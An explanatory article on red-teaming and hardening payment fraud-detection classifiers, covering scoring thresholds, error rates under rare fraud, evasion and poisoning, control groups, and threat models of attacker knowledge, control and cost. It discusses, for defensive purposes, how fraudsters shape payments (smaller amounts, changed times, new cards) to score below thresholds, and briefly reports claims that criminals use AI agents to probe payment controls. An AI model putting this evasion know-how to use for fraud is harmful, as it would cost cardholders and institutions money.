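# Red-teaming and hardening a fraud-detection classifier: adversarial retraining and decision thresholds

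## How a fraud classifier decides, and what evading it means

A fraud classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent. Banks, card issuers and payment companies train these models on past transactions with known outcomes, then use them to decide which new payments to let through. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud detectors, cites worldwide card-fraud losses of $33.41 billion for 2024. Criminals adapt to the screening, and some shape their payments so that the model scores them as ordinary. An institution can look for this weakness through authorized attacks on its own classifier, known as red-teaming. It can then harden the classifier by changing the model or its settings so that fewer disguised frauds pass. Hardening tends to stop some honest customers' payments as well, so judging it requires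 counting errors carefully.

### From payment to decision

Suppose someone enters a card number in an online shop at 2:10 a.m. and orders headphones for €240. The classifier receives the payment as raw features, values that describe this one transaction: the amount, the time, the merchant's country and the brand of card. These features are weak evidence of fraud, because many honest people shop at night. According to the survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), fraud is a property of a transaction and its context together, and the volume of payments on an account can be a better sign of fraud than any feature of a single payment.

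So the system uses the card and merchant identifiers to find earlier transactions, and computes aggregated features from them. These typically include the time since the card's last payment, and the number and total value of payments in a recent period. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) uses a 24-hour period and computes counts and amounts for the terminal (the merchant's end of the payment) as well as the cardholder. Researchers have not agreed on the best period. In the headphones example, suppose the card has six payments in the past day, when one or two would be normal. A fraudster who has just bought a stolen card number chooses the amount but usually cannot see that count. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues base their model of the attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) on this difference.

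The classifier turns all these features into a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the system flags any transaction that scores above the decision threshold. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that this threshold is typically far below 0.5. A model trained almost entirely on legitimate transactions gives nearly everything a low score, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss most fraud. If the headphones purchase scores 0.31 and the threshold is 0.20, the system flags it, even though that score, read as a probability, means the purchase is more likely legitimate than fraudulent.

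What happens to a payment depends on more than its score. In *ARMS*, Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020) describe systems from their work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, in which hand-written rules run after the model and accept the payment, decline it, or send it to an analyst. A rule can combine the score with other conditions, such as a risky amount or a blacklisted email address. Several rules can apply to one payment and lead to different actions, so each has a priority. In an example from *Transaction risk prevention*, the payment company Stripe blocks a payment with a risk score of 92 before it reaches the card network. Under the defaults in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, payments at the lower "elevated" level go to review.

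The system can also ask for more proof of identity. European and British rules require "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments, meaning two independent proofs such as a password and a registered phone. An article of the British rules, *Transaction risk analysis*, lets a provider skip this step for a remote payment that its monitoring rates as low-risk, if its fraud rate for such payments is low enough. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, providers applied the check to only 40% of electronic card payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, partly because so many are contactless. For a thief who has the card number but not the phone, a low fraud score can therefore avoid a block and may also avoid an identity check the thief would fail.

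*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the live system of the payment company Ant International, which must decide on each payment within 250 milliseconds. Fetching the histories of the user, card and device takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the model takes 47 on average. The company intervenes in only 0.5% of transactions. A limit like that fixes the share of payments the system flags, which in turn determines the threshold.

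Confirmation of whether a payment was fraudulent comes much later. Cardholders dispute payments they did not make, which produces chargebacks, and analysts record verdicts on the cases they review. Both become labels for training the next version of the model. *Towards automated feature engineering* estimates that investigators need about a week to verify alerts, so its experiment leaves a seven-day gap between training and test data.

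### Why the model is often a set of trees

Many production fraud models are gradient-boosted decision trees, built with software such as XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on features, such as whether the amount is above €200 or whether the card shows more than four payments in the past day. Each path ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in turn, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and the score is the sum of their numbers. The score therefore moves in steps. Cutting the price of the headphones from €240 to €205 may leave the score unchanged, while a further cut to €199 can send the payment down different branches of many trees at once.

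Trees suit this kind of data, which is arranged in a table. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared trees with neural networks on 45 datasets and found that trees performed better however long they tuned the networks. The networks smoothed over irregular patterns that the trees captured, and uninformative columns hurt the networks' performance more. That benchmark used balanced classes and, for its main results, at most 10,000 training rows, so it differs greatly from fraud data. Visa's *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026) gives more practical reasons for using boosted trees, which are quick to deploy, easy to interpret and good with little data.

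Trees have since lost their lead in accuracy. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested large pretrained models for tabular data on 153 datasets. The best reached an average AUC of 0.908, against 0.876 for CatBoost (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one). But it took 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while CatBoost took 1.2 on a single ordinary processor core. Tanna and colleagues put the limit for a fraud scorer at 2 milliseconds, which would rule out the large models. Ant International allows 120 milliseconds for the model alone, enough for a transformer with about 7 billion parameters. In an online test from June to October 2026, that transformer cut the loss rate by 37.88% relative to the company's boosted trees. Speed requirements therefore favor trees at some institutions but not others,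 and a team may well have to defend either kind of model.

### Counting errors when fraud is rare

The EBA and ECB report that about 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made in 2024 with cards from the European Economic Area were fraudulent, or 0.015%. Among remote card payments, mostly online purchases, the share was 0.068%. The public datasets that researchers use tend to contain a higher share of fraud. Zeng and colleagues list 0.17% for a widely used set of card transactions, 0.6% for a simulated set called Sparkov and 3.5% for IEEE-CIS, a set of online transactions.

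An invented detector makes the consequences easier to see. The example detector scores 1,000,000 transactions a month, of which 2,000 are fraud, and at its current threshold it sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate | 4,990 | 993,010 | 998,000 |
| Total | 6,590 | 993,410 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of frauds that the detector flags, here 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate transactions that it flags, here 4,990 of 998,000, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraud, here 1,600 of 6,590, or 24%. Even with an FPR this low, about three honest customers are blocked, challenged or reviewed for every fraud the detector catches.

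The culprit is the rarity of fraud. If *r* is recall, *f* the FPR and *p* the share of transactions that are fraud, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If recall stays at 80% and FPR at 0.5%, lowering *p* from the example detector's 0.2% to 0.068%, the figure for European remote card payments, reduces precision to just under 10%. At 0.015%, the figure for all card payments, precision is 2.3%. For the same reason, raising the FPR by 0.1 percentage points gives the example detector another 998 false positives a month.

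Accuracy, the share of all transactions that a detector classifies correctly, does not show this. The example detector's accuracy is 99.46%. A detector that never flags anything would catch no fraud but have an accuracy of 99.8%.

Recall, precision and FPR all depend on the threshold. To judge a model's scores without choosing one threshold, researchers often plot precision against recall at every possible threshold and take the area under the curve, the PR-AUC. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the share of fraud in the data, which is 0.002 for the example detector. The more familiar AUC can make a fraud model look better than it is. On a synthetic IBM dataset of 24 million card transactions, one model that Han and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.957 but an average precision (the usual estimate of PR-AUC) of only 0.075. Frauds mostly ranked above legitimate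 transactions, but there were so many legitimate transactions that even the small share that ranked high far outnumbered the frauds.

A recall of 80% is also high for live traffic. On the same synthetic data, Ant International's new model found 83% of frauds in the 0.5% of transactions it scored as riskiest. On the company's own payments, it found 30% at the same cutoff, and the boosted trees found 7%. The example detector flags only slightly more of its transactions, 0.66%, so a real team may start with lower recall.

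### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means shaping a fraudulent transaction so that an already trained classifier does not flag it. The system flags a transaction *x* when its fraud score *s*(*x*) is greater than the threshold *t*. To evade it, an attacker replaces a fraud that scores above *t* with an altered fraud *x′* for which *s*(*x′*) ≤ *t*. The altered transaction is called an adversarial example, whether a criminal or a tester made it. If the buyer of the headphones picks a €95 pair at six in the evening instead, and the score falls from 0.31 to 0.17, it is below the threshold of 0.20 and the system does not flag the payment.

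A fraudulent transaction evades the classifier if it scores below the decision threshold, even if it still looks suspicious. Cartella and colleagues tried attack software from image recognition on fraud data. The software counted any score below 0.5 as a success and stopped there, so it produced transactions that a real fraud threshold would still have caught. The attacks worked properly only once the researchers supplied the actual threshold.

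Attackers can also evade a classifier without mathematics. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation algorithms. Some low-scoring frauds involve no intent to evade. An unknown number of the 400 frauds that the example detector misses each month just happen to resemble honest purchases.

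In NIST's taxonomy, evasion happens at deployment, against a finished model, while poisoning happens during training, when an attacker inserts or alters training examples. Poisoning changes the classifier itself, which evasion does not, so the team has to find and remove the bad records before it can trust a retrained one. In payments, evasion can also corrupt the training data, because labels come largely from disputes. If nobody disputes an evasive fraud, it enters the next training set as a legitimate transaction, and the model learns from the wrong label.

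### Why a payment differs from a picture

Most methods for finding adversarial examples come from research on images and make two assumptions that fail for payments. The first is that an attacker can slightly change any pixel independently, within a fixed range. The second is that an attack succeeds when the classifier errs but a person sees no difference.

A payment's amount must be positive, and its category must be one that exists. Models commonly store a category as a row of columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), HopSkipJump, an attack made for images, put values as high as 247,739 into such columns when run without constraints on network traffic records. A record like that may fool the classifier in a laboratory, but nobody could submit it. A test on fraud data must use only feasible transactions,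 which obey the rules of the data and could really occur.

Many features are also beyond the attacker's reach. Zeng and colleagues give credit-bureau records, internal risk scores and account history as examples. A fraudster can alter some aggregated features only indirectly, since each purchase on a stolen card adds to that card's count for the day. Within those limits, the fraudster can still choose a good deal, because the fraudster issues the payment order in about 97% of card frauds by number, according to the European figures for 2022 to 2024. In most fraudulent bank transfers, by contrast, the criminal talks the victim into paying.

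If analysts reviewed every transaction that the example detector flags, they would see 6,590 out of a million and none of the rest. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that a fraudster doesn't need to make changes imperceptible, because getting past the automatic checks is enough. In 2021, Cartella and colleagues instead designed attacks that avoid changing the fields investigators check most often. That precaution matters if a payment still ends up in the review queue, but Lunghi and colleagues are right about payments that stay below the threshold and trigger no other rule.

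An automatic check could still pick out a strange record. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) therefore defines "imperceptible" as statistically consistent with the rest of the data, and a standard image attack clearly fails that test on a common tabular dataset. Testing an attack is also riskier for a fraudster, because each trial is a real payment and a failure may mean losing the use of the card, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can often send it many trial pictures before using one.

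### Two ways to respond

A team whose classifier can be evaded can use adversarial retraining, in which it adds adversarial examples to the training data, labels them as fraud and trains the model again. This changes the scores. The team can also move the decision threshold, which changes which payments the system flags but not their scores. The €95 headphone purchase scored 0.17, below the threshold of 0.20. Retraining is meant to raise the scores of that purchase and others like it above 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch the purchase immediately, but it would also flag every honest purchase that scores between 0.15 and 0.20.

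## Telling evasion in live traffic from ordinary change

Before a team retrains the model or moves the threshold, it needs to know whether fraudsters are shaping payments to evade detection. A count of missed frauds can't show this, because every detector misses some. The data also change for reasons unrelated to attackers, such as holidays, new merchants or new ways of paying. Practitioners call any change over time in the data a model receives *drift*, and evasion is only one of its causes. The evidence that could identify the cause arrives late or, for some payments, not at all.

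### Outcomes that arrive late

Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long an institution running a working card system took to block cards after fraud. Within an hour of the first fraud on a card, it had blocked about 1% of the affected cards, and within a day about 30%. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Some frauds, including any that successfully evaded detection, raised no suspicion until cardholders reported them, sometimes weeks later.

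In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat of Stripe reported that disputes take from a week to two months to arrive, and described leaving a 60-day gap between the newest training data and the day of training. Observation windows of 120 days or more are common in payments, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). Honest payments take longest to confirm because they count as honest only after the dispute period has passed.

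Recall for recent months can look too high because some missed frauds have not yet been reported. Suppose analysts have confirmed all 1,600 frauds that the example detector flagged last month, but customers have so far disputed only 200 of the 400 it missed. Recall appears to be 1,600 out of 1,800, or 89%, when it is really 80%. Precision can look too low. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detector with a measured precision of about 17%, far below the true figure because many of the fraudsters it flagged were not yet on the list of known cases. A fair comparison of March and April uses what the team knew 30 days after each month ended.

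Monitoring software that needs no labels can detect a change in the inputs but not a change in which inputs mean fraud, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). One popular method estimates performance from the model's own scores. According to *Evidence Sufficiency*, it typically overestimates performance when the relationship between inputs and fraud shifts. Evasion is close to a worst case for this method because an evasive fraud has a misleadingly low score, so the method counts it as almost certainly legitimate.

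### What a control group adds

When the system blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Analysts can judge some of these cases, but *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, calls such labeling extremely noisy. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that missing outcomes for rejected payments bias an estimate, whereas a delay unrelated to the model or the outcome only makes it out of date. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a study on production payments, still lacks these outcomes because it evaluates its system only on transactions that earlier controls had allowed.

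When a fraud model blocks transactions, it changes the data available to train later models, and the resulting drop in performance can look like evasion. Manapat describes training a model at Stripe, deploying it, and training another a year later with the same features and algorithm. The second did much worse in validation. Manapat attributes a drop of that size to the first model's blocking rather than to fraudsters adapting, while agreeing that they do adapt.

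The remedy is a control group. The system approves a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block, and the team waits for the outcomes. Manapat was presenting the idea by 2015. In the example from the Stripe talk, 100,000 of a million payments score above the blocking threshold. The system lets 5% of them through, and 4,000 of those 5,000 prove fraudulent. Each approved payment represents 20, which gives an estimated 80,000 frauds above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds score below it, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

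For a team that suspects evasion, the main benefit of the control group is that it helps distinguish a rise in total fraud from a shift of fraud to below the threshold. Suppose the example detector's missed frauds rise from 400 a month to 600. If the control group indicates that frauds above the threshold have also risen, from 1,600 to 2,400, recall is still 80% and total fraud has increased. If they have fallen to 1,400, total fraud hasn't changed, but recall is down to 70% because some fraud has shifted below the threshold. Evasion would produce that second pattern, but so could a change in the kinds of fraud.

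The cost is fraud that the institution could have stopped. If the example detector blocked everything it flagged, a 5% control group would approve about 330 payments a month, 80 of them fraudulent. At €240 each, the fraud would total €19,200. The resulting estimate of precision would still have a wide 95% interval, roughly 20% to 29%. Manapat refines the method by approving more payments just above the threshold, where the outcome is least certain, and almost none at the highest scores. An approved payment that had a 20% chance of approval then counts as five in the estimate. A risk department can set a monthly budget for the exercise; the talk uses $10,000 as an example.

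Some institutions can't run a control group for product or regulatory reasons. For each blocked payment, Tocker's substitute takes the ten allowed payments with the closest predicted risk and uses their fraud rate as the estimate. Its average error was 3.3 percentage points on a public card dataset, but in simulations where the risk model had the wrong form, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. Evasion makes the method less reliable because it assumes that allowed and blocked payments with the same predicted risk are equally likely to be fraud, which is no longer true once fraudsters learn what gets approved.

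### When a successful model looks like a failing one

A fall in precision, though an obvious warning sign, can be a false alarm. *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*, an October 2025 paper by Yeh, Lee and Pan of the identity-verification company Persona, describes a model that detected stolen identity documents. The model tested well, and within hours of its release fraudsters noticed that their method no longer worked and stopped. Few frauds were left to catch, so the model's measured performance collapsed. The company then withdrew the model, and the fraudsters came back.

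Yeh and colleagues give no figures for the incident in the paper, but they illustrate it in an interactive version with 950 attacks caught and 95% precision, which implies 50 false positives. If attacks dwindle while the 50 false positives remain, precision drops below 50%. The table continues the example until the model catches only 40 attacks. The missed frauds in the table are invented to show a second way to reach the same precision.

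| | Frauds caught | False positives | Frauds missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At release | 950 | 50 | 50 | 95% | 95% |
| Fraudsters give up | 40 | 50 | 2 | 44% | 95% |
| Fraudsters evade the model | 40 | 50 | 960 | 44% | 4% |

Missed frauds can be used to distinguish deterrence from evasion, but precision can't. Missed frauds show up only after the disputes come in, so the two may look identical for the first few weeks. Yeh and colleagues say that recall also falls under deterrence, but that happens only if the fraudsters the model catches quit sooner than those it misses, which is plausible but not inevitable. Fraudsters who quit may also have gone elsewhere. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) advises institutions to track where fraud is moving as well as how much they lose, since better controls on cards have pushed criminals towards scams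 in which customers authorize the payment themselves.

Persona's researchers prefer to set the share of all cases that the model may wrongly reject, say 0.1%. Reviewers label cases from the highest score down until they have found that many false rejections, which is 1,000 in a population of a million. The score at that point becomes the threshold, and the team measures how many attacks from a maintained collection score above it. This measure stays steady when fraudsters give up, but it doesn't reflect a new form of evasion until somebody adds an example to the collection.

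### Signs of evasion and their innocent explanations

**Confirmed frauds can cluster just below the threshold with or without evasion.** If a fraudster alters a payment only until it goes through, its score will often end up there, as with the €95 headphones that scored 0.17 against a threshold of 0.20. But a working model scores most frauds fairly high, so the ones it misses also tend to be near the threshold. The scores of boosted trees also change in steps, so many payments can get the same score.

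A team can check for a cluster of frauds just below the threshold by comparing fraud counts on both sides, using the control group to estimate the count above. With a threshold of 0.20, 120 frauds scoring between 0.15 and 0.20 and an estimated 130 between 0.20 and 0.25 show no sign of a cluster. Counts of 220 below and 60 above would suggest that fraudsters had altered payments to get below the threshold. If honest payments cluster at the same score, steps in the model's scores are the more likely cause. A team that has moved its threshold before can also check whether the cluster moved with it. The absence of a cluster is only weak evidence against evasion, because a large alteration can take a payment's score far below the threshold.

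Most runs of small trial payments are probably card testing, a crime that tests the card rather than the classifier. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* describes criminals making payments of a couple of dollars or less to find out whether a stolen card works, then trying larger ones. Honest customers also produce runs when a payment fails and they try again.

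The details that change between attempts help to distinguish evasion from card testing and ordinary retries. Card testers try many card numbers and leave the other details much the same. A customer retrying a failed payment repeats the same order for the same amount. Someone probing the classifier changes the amount, merchant or time after a decline, and settles on whatever works. So the team should link attempts by card, device or delivery address and read them in order. It should also watch for old patterns, since *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that fraudsters occasionally retry earlier methods to see whether the system still catches them.

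Missed frauds might differ from caught ones only in features the attacker controls. For example, they might involve the same kinds of card and account history, but smaller amounts and daytime hours. The difference may not be deliberate, even though it looks that way, because caught and missed frauds have to differ in something the model uses, or they would have the same scores. If the model gives great weight to the amount, it will miss smaller frauds whether or not anyone planned them that way.

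Comparing frauds across periods is more informative than comparing caught frauds with missed ones. If frauds overall have become smaller since the last model release but honest purchases haven't, a seasonal change is an unlikely explanation. The team can also reset the amount and hour of each missed fraud to values typical of earlier frauds and score it again. If most now score above the threshold, those two features explain why the model missed them. This still doesn't establish intent, since thieves may have switched to cheaper goods because they are easier to resell. A series of slightly different attempts, declined until one is approved, is much stronger evidence of intent.

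### Customers who send an AI agent

Some of the change in legitimate traffic now comes from AI agents that choose and pay for things for customers. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports a survey in which only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. But six banks, including Bank of America and ING, warned in September 2026 that such purchases could bring more fraud, scams and disputes.

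A classifier trained on people's purchases may lack much of its usual data when orders come through a chatbot. The fraud-prevention company Riskified tested the checkout inside ChatGPT and found that 34% of the data fraud models typically use was absent, according to The Paypers. It also found approved orders that a competent system should have declined. Such fraud gets through because data is missing, even if nobody has studied the model. The same gaps could also raise the scores of honest orders and add false positives.

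Software agents can also produce innocent runs of tiny payments. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) draws on 1,068 payments by agents buying online services. The median payment was $0.007 and 20.3% failed; in the benchmark built from these data, agents retry 70% of the failures. These figures can't be applied to card purchases in shops, because only six agents made the payments, one of them accounted for 81.6%, and they used a protocol in which software pays before it receives a result. But they show that a rule treating every run of small, repeated payments as probing would flag legitimate agents.

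It is sensible to track agent purchases as a separate group with its own normal range. That requires recognizing them, and Feedzai's product chief says in Biometric Update's *Feedzai adds AI agent detection to digital banking fraud prevention* that "personal and malicious agents can look very similar." Visa is developing a protocol to verify an agent's identity cryptographically, but verifying identity is not enough if a criminal has taken over a genuine agent. In a simulation reported in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026), the system detected 99.7% of impersonated agents but only 72% of compromised ones.

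### How much fraudsters probe

Probing of cards and simple limits is well documented. Visa, which can observe card testing across its whole network, reports that its volume rose 35% in a year while the associated losses fell 21.4%, based on figures for January to June 2026 (Visa, 2026). Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes criminals spreading their tests over many merchants to stay below limits on the number of attempts. These criminals are deliberately evading a threshold, but it applies to a count of attempts rather than a machine-learning score.

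The evidence about scores is weaker. Visa's 2026 release says that criminals use AI to test payment controls and that AI agents "could" let them do so continuously. It doesn't specify which controls. In a Canadian release on the same report, Visa describes fraudsters as already testing controls and changing tactics in real time. In Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them*, a product manager at the authentication company Entersekt describes bots that try a bank's controls, watch which payments it flags and concentrate on the weakest defenses. The article offers no case or data. A Feedzai specialist makes a similar claim in TechRadar's *Technology is reinventing fraud*, but the article treats direct AI probing of banks as a second phase that banks should prepare for.

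All these companies sell fraud protection, as does Persona, which described fraudsters who gave up within hours. The behavior they describe is plausible, since anyone whose payment fails learns something from it. But their statements don't show how often fraudsters work out what a classifier will accept. A team will learn more about that from the sequences of declined and approved attempts in its own records.

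## Setting out what the attacker knows, controls and can afford

Before testing a fraud classifier, a team has to decide what its testers may do. Security engineers write this down in a threat model, which describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, control over the data and resources. The goal here is evasion. The other three take judgment, and those choices can determine the test's result. Testers who may rewrite any number in a transaction's record will make almost any classifier look hopeless, but a weak classifier may look safe if they may change only the amount, and by no more than 5%.

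### Knowledge

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors of fraudulent online bank transfers. It listed five things an attacker might know: the training data, the features the detector computes, its learning algorithm, its trained parameters and the victim's past transactions. It used these to define four levels of attacker knowledge.

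| Level | Transaction data | How the bank computes features | Algorithm and parameters | Victim's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | An old dataset, or another bank's | Unknown | Unknown | One month |
| Black-box with data | The bank's own training data | Unknown | Unknown | Full |
| Gray-box | An old dataset | Known | Unknown | One month |
| White-box | The bank's own training data | Known | Known | Full |

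A gray-box attacker knows how the bank turns payments into features but has never seen its training data. An attacker at the "black-box with data" level has the data but doesn't know the method, so gray-box is not simply a step up from that level. For the white-box level, the researchers imagine an intern at the bank who has collected everything.

Even the black-box level assumes an attacker with resources that someone who has only bought a stolen card number lacks. The attacker must obtain a month of the victim's transactions, which averages 18 among customers who make more than five a month. The attacker must also have a bank's dataset to train a surrogate model and be able to make transfers in the victim's name. Carminati and colleagues consider the dataset the hardest of these to obtain and suggest that malware on the victim's device could supply the rest.

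"Black-box" also means different things in different papers. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers, only five of them about finance, and uses the term for attackers who can't see inside a model but can observe its output for a given input. By that definition, 32 of the 61 attacks in the review are black-box, 23 white-box and 6 gray-box. But Carminati's black-box attacker sends the bank no trial payments and relies on the surrogate model instead. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) lets its simulated attacker see the fraud score. In FRAUD-RLA, by Lunghi and colleagues, the attacker sees only whether each payment goes through, but may know how the system computes its features.

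A tester who sees the score for the headphones purchase fall from 0.31 to 0.27 knows that the last change helped, while one who sees only a second refusal learns much less. So a threat model should list what the attacker has, including the kind of feedback and the number of tries, rather than just name a level.

### Control

Lunghi and colleagues divide a transaction's features into three groups, written *x* = ⟨*x*c, *x*k, *x*u⟩: those the attacker controls, those the attacker knows but can't change, and those the attacker doesn't know. In the headphones example, the thief controls the amount and the time, knows the card's brand, and doesn't know that the card has already made six payments that day.

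The same feature can belong to different groups for different attackers. An attacker whose malware reads a victim's account would know the six payments, but not features computed from the shop's history, such as how many frauds the shop has had lately. In the bank-transfer study, the attacker fully controlled only the amount and the time, because the money had to go to an accomplice's account. A card thief can often choose among shops as well.

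Testers can record these limits in a mask, a list that marks each feature as changeable or frozen. When Zeng and colleagues applied one to the IEEE-CIS online transactions, the average number of feasible alterations that changed the model's decision fell from 93.7 to 4.3, because the mask froze most of the useful features. The mask gave no such protection on a set of loan records, where the model relied on fields that applicants can influence.

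A mask isn't enough for aggregated features, because they change when the payment does. In an example from Melo and colleagues, a card's total for the past hour is 1,200, including a current payment of 100. If the attacker reduces that payment to 50, the total becomes 1,150, so freezing it at 1,200 would make the record inconsistent.

Changing the time can alter more features, because it changes which earlier payments fall within each period. Suppose the headphones thief waits from 2:10 a.m. until 6 p.m. If two of the card's six payments were made before 6 p.m. the previous day, they drop out of the 24-hour window and the count falls to four. Features based on the past hour or week may also change, and so may features describing activity at the shop. Switching to a different stolen card replaces the card's entire history.

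Working backwards from a desired aggregate to real payments is much harder. An attack designed for images would alter the model's inputs directly and might return a record with an amount of €95, one payment in the past day and a daily total of €400. No series of payments could produce that record, because a card whose only payment in the past day was €95 has a daily total of €95.

Other combinations are possible but hard to arrange. Melo and colleagues consider raising a card's daily count from 5 to 12. Seven other payments would have to move into the window, and each move would change other aggregates. Lowering a count is no easier for a fraudster, who can't undo earlier payments and must wait for them to drop out of the window or use another card. A sound test therefore changes only raw features, recomputes every aggregate that depends on them, and then scores the result. Carminati and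 colleagues worked in this order, combining each proposed amount and time with the victim's earlier transactions before scoring it.

### Cost

Some changes are much easier for an attacker to make than others. Melo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Feedzai, interviewed fraud experts and gave each kind of change a difficulty score, scaled so that making every change to the maximum scores 100.

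| Change | Cost | What the attacker does |
|---|---:|---|
| Network | 3 | Connects from a different internet address |
| Geolocation | 4 | Appears to be somewhere else |
| Time | Up to 18 | Moves the payment by up to a week |
| Amount | Up to 26 | Pays between 2% and five times the original amount |
| Card reset | 33 | Uses another card with otherwise similar details |
| Full card switch | 49 | Uses a card with different details throughout |

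The 49 points for a switch already include the 33 for a reset. The attack budget is the maximum total points for the changes to one transaction. A budget of 30 therefore excludes any new card, while 65 allows a full switch and leaves 16 points. The researchers used both budgets to test disguises on the same card separately from changes of card.

The points needed to change the time and amount rise with the logarithm of the change. If the maximums of 18 and 26 apply to the largest changes allowed, cutting the headphones purchase from €240 to €95 takes about 6 points, and moving it from 2:10 a.m. to 6 p.m. takes about 16. The total of 22 is within a budget of 30.

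The researchers call their values illustrative, and some of the results are odd. The formula measures time in milliseconds, so a one-minute delay uses almost 10 points, more than half of what a one-week delay uses. The amount rule also lets a tester with 30 points reduce the €240 purchase to €4.80. That may well evade the detector, but a thief would gain almost nothing from it.

Still, the table describes a fraudster's choices better than an equal numerical limit on every feature, the usual approach in image research. Zeng and colleagues allow each of the model's inputs to move by at most 0.1. For a numerical feature, that is a tenth of a standard deviation, so if amounts had a standard deviation of €150, the headphones price could move by €15. A category can't change at all, because that would require a column to go from 0 to 1. But the limit applies to each feature separately, so a tester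 may move every unmasked numerical feature at once. Zeng and colleagues describe the limit as a stress test, not a full economic model of an attack.

Pricing an attacker's changes in money makes them easier to compare. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that the cost of a change, such as switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, matters far more than whether it is "imperceptible". For the IEEE-CIS data, they assume it costs $0.10 to change the device type, $0.20 to change the email domain and $20 to get a different type of card. They price email above devices partly because people typically had to register new addresses by hand, but capable software agents have since made that assumption doubtful.

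Their simplest attacker has a fixed budget *ε* and accepts any altered transaction *x′* for which

*c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*,

where *c* is the total cost of turning *x* into *x′*. A second attacker cares about profit and requires

*g*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *τ*,

where *g* is the gain from the fraud and *τ* the smallest acceptable profit. If the gain doesn't change, this attacker can spend up to *g* − *τ*, so the budget depends on the size of the fraud. Someone who wants at least $10 could spend $230 disguising a $240 fraud but only $15 on a $25 fraud, which isn't enough for a new card. A fixed budget of $30 would buy the card in both cases.

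Kireev and colleagues use the transaction amount as the attacker's gain and hold it constant in their main experiments. A card thief can change the amount, so a fraud team should calculate the gain after the change. The €4.80 purchase then fails any sensible profit requirement. The full price overstates what a thief earns by reselling headphones, but it errs on the side of caution. The formula can also include the risk of getting caught. For example, a 30% chance of losing a $20 card adds an expected cost of $6.

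A team can't simply convert one scale into the other. Both studies treat the card as the expensive part, but the ratios differ. A card reset costs 11 times as much as a network change in the Melo table, while a new card costs 200 times as much as a change of device in dollars. According to Kireev and colleagues, the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. This reasoning is sound, but it encourages low estimates, and a defense built for an attacker who can afford almost any change may block more honest customers.

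### Worst case or likely case

One view is that tests should assume the attacker knows everything. The security engineering principle of "no security through obscurity" holds that secret details may always leak. For instance, an employee could copy a fraud model. Carminati and colleagues accept that full knowledge is a strong assumption but use it to find an upper bound on the damage.

Lunghi and colleagues agree that a skilled attacker could in principle discover anything about a system, but doubt that many could do so often enough to threaten it. They assume that attackers may know the general design but not the trained weights, which change over time. They also criticize Carminati's threat model for relying on malware, since infecting a device and watching its owner's payments is much harder than stealing a card. Every trial is a real payment, so a fraudster's supply of cards limits how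 many they can run.

A fraudster can't be sure that an approved payment has escaped detection. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), written with the payment company Worldline, points out that investigators may block a card after the system has let a payment through. The fraudster then can't be sure which payment led to the block. With unlimited cards, the fraudster could avoid this problem by using each one only once. The paper leaves open how many cards would make an attacker a realistic threat.

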